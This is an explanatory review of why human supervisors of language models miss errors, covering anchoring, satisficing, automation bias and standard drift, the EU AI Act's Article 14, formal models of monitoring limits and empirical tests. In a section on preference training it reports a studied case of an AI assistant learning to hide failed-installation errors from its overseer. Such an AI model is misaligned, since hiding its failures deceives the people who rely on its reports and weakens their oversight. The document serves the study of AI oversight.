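# How human supervisors of language models fail: thin context, anchoring, accepted errors and shifting standards

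## The human supervisor's tasks and the ways they fail

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it has received. Many people now use one for work they once did themselves, such as drafting letters, summarising files, writing code or translating. In much of this work, a person remains responsible for the result. This supervisor gives the model background material, judges what it writes and corrects it. Someone has to check the output because a model can write false sentences that are well formed and sound confident.

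Supervisors fail too, and researchers were studying how they fail in control rooms, cockpits and psychology laboratories long before language models existed. Many of these failures leave no trace in the *record*, which is everything the model can read: instructions, documents, its own output and the supervisor's replies.

### The loop

The work runs in rounds. The supervisor first supplies *reference material* (the documents, definitions, examples and facts the model should work from) and then states the task. The model returns a draft, which the supervisor reads and either accepts or corrects. Accepted text usually stays in the conversation or goes into a folder of approved examples, and the model reads it in the next round.

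In an invented example, a hospital translator turns patient leaflets from English into Polish. For years she wrote the translations herself. Now she gives a model her glossary of about four hundred terms and a few earlier leaflets, asks it to translate a new one, and checks the result sentence by sentence. When she is satisfied, she clicks "accept". The software files the finished leaflet with the others, and the following week the model receives it as an example of the hospital's style.

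Her *standard* is her own sense of what counts as correct or good enough. Her *acceptance threshold* is how good a draft must seem before she lets it pass, and on a bad day it may be well below her standard. Her *catch rate* is the share of the model's errors that she notices and corrects. It can't be calculated from her corrections alone, because they don't include the errors she missed. Calculating it requires an *outside reference*, which is information from beyond the record that can settle whether an output is right. For a leaflet, this might come from the pharmacist who wrote the English or a Polish-speaking patient who explains what instructions they took from it.

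### What goes wrong with the leaflets

Errors can start with a glossary that leaves out everyday words. A leaflet being translated into Polish tells patients to take a diabetes tablet "with your tea". In much of northern England, tea is the evening meal. The glossary covers drug names, wards and procedures, but nobody thought to add "tea", so the model translates it as the drink. The Polish reads well and nothing in the record contradicts it, but a patient who follows it may take the tablet with their first cup of tea in the morning.

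The model's draft also changes how the translator works. She used to read an English paragraph, look away and write her own in Polish. Now she edits Polish text that is already on the screen. In a leaflet on wound care, she would have moved the warning about fever to the top, but with the model's version in front of her she fixes a comma and swaps two adjectives. Each sentence is defensible, but the leaflet is worse than the one she would have written.

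Further down, the English instruction is to change the dressing every other day, but in the Polish it is every day. The Polish sentence is fluent, and she passes it without checking the English. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, collects several reasons to expect this: people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, models write fluently whether or not they are accurate, and reviewers check less when errors are rare.

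Other changes take months. The model tends to use impersonal phrasing, such as "it is recommended that fluids be consumed", where the translator always wrote "drink plenty of water". In March she changes it every time. By June she changes it only now and then, and by September it sounds to her like normal leaflet language. This is *standard drift*, a gradual change in the standard a person applies to the same material. *Drifted output* is output that has moved away from the original goal or facts in small steps, each of which looks acceptable. In the hospital each makes the other worse, since every leaflet she accepts in June is an example for the model in July.

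She also gains unwarranted confidence as the archive grows. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) pointed out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people become more confident when their evidence agrees, even if it agrees only because it is redundant. Twelve leaflets with the same phrase look like twelve confirmations, though eleven of them may be copies of the first.

Finally, the supervisor counts her corrections. She made eighteen per leaflet in March and makes six in September, so she tells her manager that the model has learned the house style. She may be right, but she may also be catching fewer errors. Suppose each March draft held 24 errors and she caught three-quarters of them. If she still catches three-quarters in September, the model now makes eight errors per leaflet and two reach patients. If the model still makes 24, she now catches only a quarter and eighteen reach patients. In Naito's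 general form, *V* outputs each have a probability *p* of containing an error and the reviewer detects each error with probability *d*, so the institution observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*).

If the second case is true, her report to the manager shows *miscalibration*, a mismatch between how reliable someone believes a judgement to be and how reliable it is. Experience seldom corrects it. Tversky and Kahneman explain that to discover that only half of their "90 percent sure" predictions come true, people would have to group predictions by confidence and keep a tally, which they do not naturally do. The translator tallies the errors she catches, but a lapse that lets errors through also lowers that tally, so she can't rely on it to notice the lapse. This is *self-concealing miscalibration*, which removes the signs that would alert the person to it.

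### Different causes behind the same click

A click on "accept" that lets an error through looks the same whatever led to it, but the cause matters for preventing the next one. The example of the tablet and the tea can illustrate several causes.

Perhaps the translator did not know the other meaning of "tea". If she learned her English in London, she may have known it only as a drink, and rereading the sentence would not have shown her anything wrong. More care would not have helped, but one more line in the glossary would have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits a classic paper on automation, restates that paper's point that unskilled monitors in industrial plants would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

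If she knows the local usage well, the cause may instead be *anchoring*, the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgement. In that case, seeing the Polish word for the drink influenced how she read the English, and she would have written "evening meal" if she had translated the line before seeing the draft. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45 among those who saw it land on 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a model's draft usually contains a good deal of relevant information, so starting from it is often sensible, and it is a bias only when the draft pulls the judgement further than that information justifies.

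Or she stopped too early. The sentence sounded right, so she moved on, although another thirty seconds would have exposed the error. This is called *satisficing*, which means stopping at the first option that seems good enough. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations decide. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a chooser who examines options one after another and takes the first that meets an "aspiration level". One of his examples was selling a house, where offers arrive in a fixed order. A model that presents a single finished draft creates a similar situation, except that the supervisor may never see a second draft.

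In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon stressed that the rule lets people choose with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information, and he did not regard it as a vice. A translator who checked every word against three authorities would finish very few leaflets. The rule does harm when she judges accuracy by something quicker to assess, such as fluency.

Simon's model also contains an early version of the moving standard. Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A language model that supplies good drafts should therefore make the translator more demanding, which doesn't fit easily with the story of her decline. But Simon himself called the rule about aspiration levels "a vague principle", and it doesn't specify what happens when a person cannot easily see the quality in question. The translator might come to expect better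 style but accept less accuracy.

Anchoring and satisficing can also work together. According to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a 2006 paper in *Psychological Science*, people who adjust from an anchor they generated themselves tend to satisfice, stopping once they reach a plausible value unless they are able and willing to search for a more accurate one. The finding extends to a model's draft only by analogy, because the supervisor did not generate that starting point.

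*Automation bias* depends on the source being a machine. It means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). The translator commits the first kind if she thinks "tea" means the meal but accepts the model's version because she assumes there was a good reason for it. She commits the second if her software highlights doubtful phrases but not "tea", and she reads only the highlighted ones. A useful test is to imagine the same draft coming from a new colleague. If she would have queried the word then, deference to the machine at least partly explains why she let it through.

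The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent review of the subject, defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Its evidence for both kinds of error comes from aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems. For AI, it cites evidence from medical diagnosis and from an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort looks as much like satisficing as like deference, which suggests that researchers use "automation bias" for more than one mechanism. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, and that little research has followed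 users over long periods.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this discussion draws on *Ironies of Automation*, which the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote decades before language models. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

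Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic control system "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then, ironically, asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge, at some higher level, whether they look "acceptable". If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should accept or reject its decisions.

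The translator is better placed than that. She has the English beside her, can go back over a sentence, and may well know more than the model about any single line. Bainbridge's best-known figure is that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This doesn't apply directly to the translator, because she is reading a leaflet rather than monitoring a display.

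Other parts of Bainbridge's argument also apply closely to the translator. Operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a translator can easily tick a compulsory box marked "I have checked this translation" in the same way. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. A translator who wrote her own version before opening the model's draft would avoid anchoring on it, but would lose much of the time the model was meant to save.

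Supervisors can also lose skill, because knowledge becomes harder to retrieve when people do not use it. Bainbridge worried that the monitors of her day were relying on skills they had gained by running plants manually. The translator wrote leaflets for years before the model arrived, but the successor the hospital hires to review drafts will not have had that practice.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to control. Errors by a language model writing in Polish can be hard to notice for a similar reason, since a sentence with a wrong word in it is usually still fluent.

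### Why the law depends on the overseer

The EU AI Act also relies on this human check. *Article 14* (consolidated text) requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. Providers must supply each system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of doing so here.

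Awareness is a modest requirement, and Article 14 does not mention anchoring, satisficing or shifting standards, although its duty concerning anomalies might cover some of their effects. It requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Naito calls human review a "load-bearing" premise of AI governance, and Article 14 is the first provision he cites.

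The duty does not bind anyone yet. High-risk obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and a year later for AI in regulated products, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

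The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements. The same regulation relaxed a duty that directly affects supervisors. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support that literacy. A tool for translating leaflets would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the quality of the check would be up to the hospital and the translator.

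## Formal models of why the failures are hard to detect

A hospital that wanted to know how well its translator checks the leaflets would probably start with the software, which stores every draft and click. Several recent formal models help explain why those records might not reveal any failures. The models describe idealised supervisors, so they can show that a failure would stay hidden under certain assumptions, but not how often real people fail in that way.

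### Two runs with the same record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, study AI systems that carry out long tasks towards a goal set by a person or institution. The goal has drifted if the system is in effect pursuing something else. Their Proposition 1 is that if two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the goal has drifted in only one, a monitor that reads only the record cannot be right about both.

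The proof is that a monitor given the same input twice gives the same verdict twice, but these two runs need different verdicts. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. Only an outside reference can separate the two cases. Li and colleagues call the point where this reference enters an "anchor", which is unrelated to anchoring in psychology. Their example is a bibliography entry, which can have authors, a title, a journal and a year whether or not the paper exists. A checker who reads only the citing paper sees the same text either way.

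The leaflet about the diabetes tablet gives another such pair. In one hospital the leaflet's writer used "with your tea" to mean the evening meal, and in another the writer meant the drink. The English text, the glossary and the Polish draft could be identical in both hospitals, so a model could not determine from them with certainty which hospital it was working for.

Li and colleagues note that each new use of the proposition needs its own pair of runs, and the supervisor's check provides such a pair. In the first run, the translator compares every Polish sentence with the English, finds nothing wrong and types "fine, continue". In the second, she types the same words without reading the draft. If everything else is the same, the model receives identical text in both runs and cannot determine whether anyone checked its work.

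The result rules out only a monitor that is always right, so a monitor could still be right most of the time. If the leaflet gives the address of a hospital in Leeds, "tea" more likely means the meal. If the software also logs times, the two approvals may look different. An approval that arrives four seconds after a long draft is suspicious, although the translator might have read the draft on paper. Li and colleagues accept that statistical detectors can be useful, but people have to validate them against reference labels, which again come from outside the record.

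The proposition also doesn't apply when the record already contains evidence of the error. The English instruction to change a dressing every other day appears next to the Polish for "every day", so a model that reread both could find the contradiction, and models do sometimes catch human errors this way. How much the proposition matters for a particular job therefore depends on what share of its errors resemble "tea" rather than the dressing, which the proof cannot determine.

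### What a falling number of corrections can mean

The translator's correction count is similarly ambiguous, since it falls both when the drafts improve and when she misses more errors. Draft quality and the share of errors she misses can also change at the same time, as in this invented example with 100 passages.

| Errors in the drafts | Catch rate | Corrections | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
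| 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

Between the first row and the last, the model's error rate doubles, yet corrections fall from 8 to 6 while missed errors rise from 2 to 14. A manager who saw only the corrections would conclude that the drafts had improved by a quarter. Corrections fall whenever the catch rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of errors grows.

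The count can also mislead in the other direction. A manager who started watching at the second row would see corrections double from 3 to 6 and might praise the translator for being more vigilant, although she is as inattentive as before and the model has got worse. Six corrections show only that the drafts contained at least six errors. A reviewer who caught all six errors and one who caught six out of sixty would both produce that count.

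*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the overseer's work as a control loop in which people keep adjusting what they do according to feedback about its effects. This works only if the feedback leads people to correct their lapses. The translator's own count of errors has the opposite effect, because it falls when her attention lapses and so gives her a reason to pay even less attention. To correct this, someone has to find out how many errors the drafts contained, for example by planting known errors in them.

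### Better drafts or a lower threshold

Managers may prefer to track the approval rate, the share of passages that the translator accepts without changes, but it has the same weakness. Signal detection theory explains precisely why. The theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain, as when a doctor looks for disease in a test result. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair output from AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

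Signal detection theory separates two properties of a reviewer. Sensitivity, *d*′, is how well they can tell sound work from faulty work. The criterion, *c*, is a supervisor's threshold for accepting work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that review recommendations, points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they see the difference better or because they have become more suspicious, so an accuracy score alone doesn't show which has happened.

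To see how this affects the approval rate, suppose the translator forms an impression of each passage's quality. Her impressions of sound passages are normally distributed around one average, and those of faulty passages around a lower one. At the start, the averages are two standard deviations apart, and she sets her threshold for approval halfway between them. The table compares three later situations with that starting point.

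| Situation | Errors per 100 passages | Catch rate | Sound passages rejected | Approval rate | Missed errors per 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 84% | 16% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Better drafts | 5 | 84% | 16% | 81% | 0.8 |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 69% | 7% | 81% | 6.2 |
| Half the sensitivity, with the threshold set to match | 20 | 45% | 13% | 81% | 11.0 |

The approval rate rises from 70% to 81% in all three cases, so the translator's manager would see the same chart each time. But the number of errors that reach patients falls to a quarter of its earlier level in one case, nearly doubles in another and more than triples in the third.

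The catch rate, *H*, and the share of sound passages wrongly rejected, *F*, are enough to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, and the criterion is −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]. In the table's third row, sensitivity is still 2, but the criterion has moved from 0 to 0.5. However, calculating *H* and *F* still requires an outside reference. A model of voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, also assumes that the voter has a threshold.

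*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports such a shift in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. When the recommendation came alone or with an explanation, their threshold also fell between the training and test rounds, and comparing accuracy alone would have missed both effects.

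The threshold in that experiment was for declaring a theme present, which differs slightly from accepting an AI's draft. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but they base this on lay participants. Those who knew more about the task had better sensitivity and no different threshold, which is weak evidence about professionals with twenty years of practice.

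A lower threshold isn't always a lapse, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI, gives the standard formula for the best place to draw the line. A reviewer should reject a passage when the evidence for an error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(probability the passage is sound ÷ probability it is faulty) × (what is at stake when the passage is sound ÷ what is at stake when it is faulty).

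As errors become rarer, the first fraction grows and the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything. Suppose the stakes are four times as high for a faulty passage as for a sound one. The translator's original line is then optimal when 20% of passages contain errors. If the error rate falls to 5%, she should become more lenient, which would lower her catch rate from 84% to about 59%. Missed errors would still fall, from 3.2 per hundred passages to about 2.1. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result for people advised by an AI. A general tendency to accept its advice improves their performance when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt it when they are more accurate.

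So the translator's lower threshold in September might be a sensible response to better drafts. That depends on whether the drafts really are better, which she judges largely by her own checking.

### When skipping a check pays

Whether a supervisor checks a draft, and for how long, also depends on what the supervisor believes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the condition under which checking is worth the time. Let *p* be the probability that a draft contains an error, as in Naito's formula. Finding an existing error takes *k* minutes on average, repairing it takes *r* minutes, and missing it takes up *c* minutes of someone's time later.

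In the simplest model of searching, every further minute gives the same chance of finding an error that is still there. The first minute of checking then finds one with a probability of about *p*/*k*, and saves *c* − *r* minutes if it does. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving is larger than the minute it takes, which means

*p* > *k*/(*c* − *r*).

Lijo's example, which uses reasoning similar to Simon's, assumes that checking an output takes five minutes, repairing an error found by the check takes ten minutes, and putting right an error that escapes takes ten hours. The break-even error rate is about 0.85%, and a supervisor whose model makes errors less often than that would save time overall by not checking.

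In Lijo's model, when *p* is above the break-even rate, the best checking time is *k* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of *p* to that rate. If 10% of drafts contain errors, the best checking time is about twelve minutes per draft, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. That percentage is the same for any *p* above the break-even rate, because a supervisor with a better model checks for less time. Better drafts therefore save time but don't reduce the share that go out with errors until *p* falls below the break-even rate and the drafts need no checking.

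All of this assumes that the supervisor knows *p*. If the translator believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when 10% do, she will check for less than a minute under the same rule, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with errors. She saves about twelve minutes of checking per draft, but once the later effects of missed errors are counted, each draft takes about 33 minutes more than it should. The loss comes from her estimate of *p*, since she applied the rule correctly. By contrast, overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about seven minutes.

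The exact numbers depend on the assumption about searching, and the logarithm disappears under other assumptions. But Lijo proves that a supervisor who trusts the model too much never checks longer, and never misses fewer errors, than one with an accurate belief. An experiment with an AI reviewer, which checked figures in business briefs against company filings, fitted this prediction. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment included no human reviewers.

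The condition can also fail because most of the harm from an error falls on people other than the checker. An error in a leaflet may take up ten hours of the hospital's and its patients' time, but if the translator loses only one of those hours, her own break-even rate rises to 10%. Skipping every check could then be the right choice for her own workload.

Correcting a wrong belief requires thorough checks. Lijo calculates that a supervisor must thoroughly audit 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Quickly approving 352 drafts provides no such evidence, though it may well feel as if it does.

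*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how such a belief can sustain itself. In the model, people repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Verifying shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and more optimistic signal. Someone who has stopped verifying therefore gets little evidence that would persuade them to start again. Biswas built this asymmetry into the model, so the simulation shows what would follow if people learned this way, not whether they do.

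Overreliance can get worse when people see colleagues accepting answers unchecked and find that choice more attractive as a result. Biswas's measure of overreliance weights each unchecked answer by how wrong it was. With a poor AI and hard tasks, this measure rose from about 0.30 without the influence of colleagues to about 0.51 with it.

### How missed errors add up over a long task

The translator deals with one leaflet at a time, but an AI agent may work through a hundred steps, each building on the last. Li and colleagues prove that certifying every system in advance cannot replace checks during such work, because for a broad enough class of programs, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether a program will keep its goal forever. They therefore ask how far apart the checks can be.

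In their notation, *p* is the probability that a step is correct if all earlier steps were correct. (In Naito's formula it was the probability of an error.) A segment of *L* steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. If this must not fall below a target *τ*, the longest permissible segment is

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 51% for 13 steps and falls below half at 14.

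The supervisor enters the model at the end of each segment. Li and colleagues assume that the checker leaves correct work alone and repairs a faulty segment with a probability of at least *q*. Each segment then ends in a correct state with a probability of at least *p*ᴸ + (1 − *p*ᴸ)*q*. Over *k* checks, the probability that at least one leaves an error in place is at most

1 − [*p*ᴸ + (1 − *p*ᴸ)*q*]ᵏ.

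A 100-step task split into 13-step segments needs eight checks. If the checker repairs 99% of faulty segments, the bound is 3.8%. It rises to about 33% if the checker repairs 90%, and to about 89% if the checker repairs half.

These figures are upper bounds, not predictions. Steps may be more reliable than the assumed minimum, and a system may repair its own mistake before the check. The bound also counts a failed check even if a later one corrects the error. For these reasons Li and colleagues warn against using the bounds to rank different ways of checking. A single check at the end, by the checker who repairs 99%, has a bound of only 1%, but that figure leaves out earlier errors, which may have become irreversible.

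*q* appears in the second formula but not in the first, so the recommended spacing is 13 steps whether the checker repairs nearly everything or nothing. An organisation with a failing supervisor could follow the schedule exactly, record eight completed checks and still have almost no protection.

The value of *q* also has to hold at every check, so if a supervisor starts at 99% and tires to 50% by the eighth check, *q* is only 50%. A supervisor who sometimes "corrects" a sentence that was right violates the assumption that checking does no harm. Li and colleagues say that people must measure *p* and *q* in each deployment. The first table in this section illustrates why they cannot calculate *q* from the number of corrections.

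### How a mistake becomes a preference

A missed error may do further damage if developers train a model on the supervisor's responses. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm infers a score that would explain their choices, and training pushes the model towards outputs with high scores.

Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything that happened. If the person also picks the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the person sees only part of what happened. The person then judges each output by what they believe probably happened, but the algorithm still treats the choice as a judgement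 of what did happen. It therefore learns how good an outcome looks to the person instead of how good it is.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The installation may fail, and the assistant can use a command that hides the error message. A log without an error could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried the installation. If the person considers hiding unlikely enough, they prefer the clean log to one with an error, and training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". With a sceptical person, the assistant can instead learn to produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work, which they call "overjustification". Their proof covers cases where what happened fully determines what the person sees. In these cases, a policy that is best by the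 learned score but not by the true score must show at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is best by the true score but not by the learned one.

The translator's approval of "every day" can have a similar effect. She didn't look at the English for that sentence, so she judged it as if the English were missing. She approved it because it read well, but a training algorithm designed on the assumption that she saw everything treats her approval as evidence that the translation is right.

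One possible remedy is to tell the algorithm what the person could see and what they tend to believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the standard method had failed, and the algorithm found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because several different sets of values can produce exactly the same choices, even when the algorithm knows the person's beliefs perfectly. More feedback of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

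The model idealises the supervisor as someone with fixed values who judges consistently from one comparison to the next, so it does not cover a supervisor whose standard drifts. The theorem also applies to training, not to a language model that is only given old leaflets as examples, although an approved mistake in one of those leaflets could easily lead to another like it.

### The supervisor as an oracle

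In 1939 Alan Turing described an "oracle machine", an ordinary computer that can stop and send an outside "oracle" the questions it cannot answer itself. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to describe people who work with AI, with the person as the oracle.

They distinguish arrangements by how much influence the person's answer has. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In an "endpoint action" the machine hands over once, and the person's answer is the final result. In an "involved interaction" the person answers repeatedly, and each answer can change what the machine does next. The translator would be a trivial monitor if her software offered only "accept" and "discard". Editing a finished draft is an endpoint action. A long conversation about how to phrase the leaflet is an involved interaction.

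Chiodo and colleagues call the human an "oracle" but explicitly reject the assumption that this person is always right. The machine asks because its developers could not program the answer, so it has to use the answer it gets and treat it as "true" to some extent. There would be no reason to ask if it treated every answer as worthless. Developers should allow for human mistakes, but the formal model gives the machine no independent way to recognise them.

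Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more influence and makes the machine's work easier to follow. They also warn that a person may tire over a long exchange and that biases may build up across many decisions. Li and colleagues criticise their approach for not asking what justifies relying on the human input. For a supervisor whose attention is failing, that is the more important question, because consulting the supervisor more often helps only if the answers are good.

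In the oracle model, Chiodo and colleagues allow the supervisor's answer to depend on when she is asked, and they cite radiologists who judge prostate images more pessimistically later in the day. The translator can therefore reject "it is recommended that fluids be consumed" in March and accept it in September without breaking any rule of the model. Both count as the oracle's answers, whether she changed her mind for good reasons or stopped noticing such phrasing.

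## Tests of models: missing context, wrong corrections and errors that build up

Researchers can study part of the supervisor's failure without a supervisor by writing that side of the exchange themselves. They leave out a definition or put in a mistake, then compare the model's output with an answer they already have. With the diabetes leaflet, they would run the same translation with and without a glossary entry for "tea".

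### When a definition is missing

Commercial contracts contain many words like "tea". A distribution agreement may define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A, while a clause many pages later requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Someone who has read only the later clause would probably think, wrongly, that the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list.

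Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote multiple-choice questions about such terms and gave them to three language models with and without the definition. Some questions came from real contracts, online communities and software documentation. The best-controlled set used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so Wu and Xiao could decide beforehand which words would have a new meaning. Without the definitions, two of the models made errors at these rates:

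| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words with a local meaning caused more errors than words that no model could have seen before. People compiling a glossary tend to list the terms that look difficult, so they can miss these familiar words, as the hospital's glossary does by including drug names but not "tea".

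People often check a doubtful answer by asking again to see whether it changes. This can expose chance errors, since models usually choose their words partly at random. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question, and for 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. The answers were not independent, because each started from the same text with the same line missing, and asking again cannot supply what Exhibit A contains. If they had been independent, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, ten wrong answers in a row would have occurred about six times in a million questions. Taking the majority of the ten answers still left 62% of the original errors in place.

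Asking a different model was of limited help because it often made the same errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made on the same questions, compared with the 29% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Wu and Xiao measured how often a wrong answer would look more doubtful than a right one, with 0.5 meaning chance. For familiar words with a new meaning, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. These results quantify the formal limit on what can be learned from a record.

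Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition of a term raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model first wrote its own explanation of the term, its accuracy was only 71%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. A supervisor would therefore gain little by telling a model to define its terms before it starts.

Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Adding the extracted definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors, but it also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

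Models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 of them, a sample chosen to include many doubtful ones, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported by the source. Removing those 14 did not change the count of 93 repeated errors. The multiple-choice format also prevented the models from asking which meaning the writer intended, as they could in a conversation.

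### When people choose what to tell the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let 1,298 adults in the UK decide what information to leave out, whereas the researchers decided this in Wu and Xiao's tests. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario as though it had happened at home, then consulted either one of three language models or any source they would normally use.

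The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. When participants described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of these participants named one in their final answers. People who had used other sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

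Incomplete information explains part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant facts. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise estimate. The models also made mistakes. Two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

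The second drop, from the conversation to the final answer, has more to do with judging output. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

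Describing the 94.9% as the score of models "alone" is a little misleading. Those models worked from a text by three doctors who knew which symptoms mattered, so the comparison is partly between information from experts and information from non-experts. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old now. A newer model might ask better questions and so recover some of what people leave out, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion.

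### When the supervisor states something false

Supervisors also give models wrong information. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 false premises. One, contained in a request to summarize Einstein's acceptance speech, is that he won his Nobel Prize for relativity. He won it for explaining the photoelectric effect. The researchers presented each premise first by itself and then inside a routine task, with some background about the user, a required format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

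All eight models corrected fewer false premises inside a task than when the premises stood alone. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%. The drop was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 99.0% to 68.3%, and smallest for Qwen3.5-Plus, from 98.7% to 79.7%.

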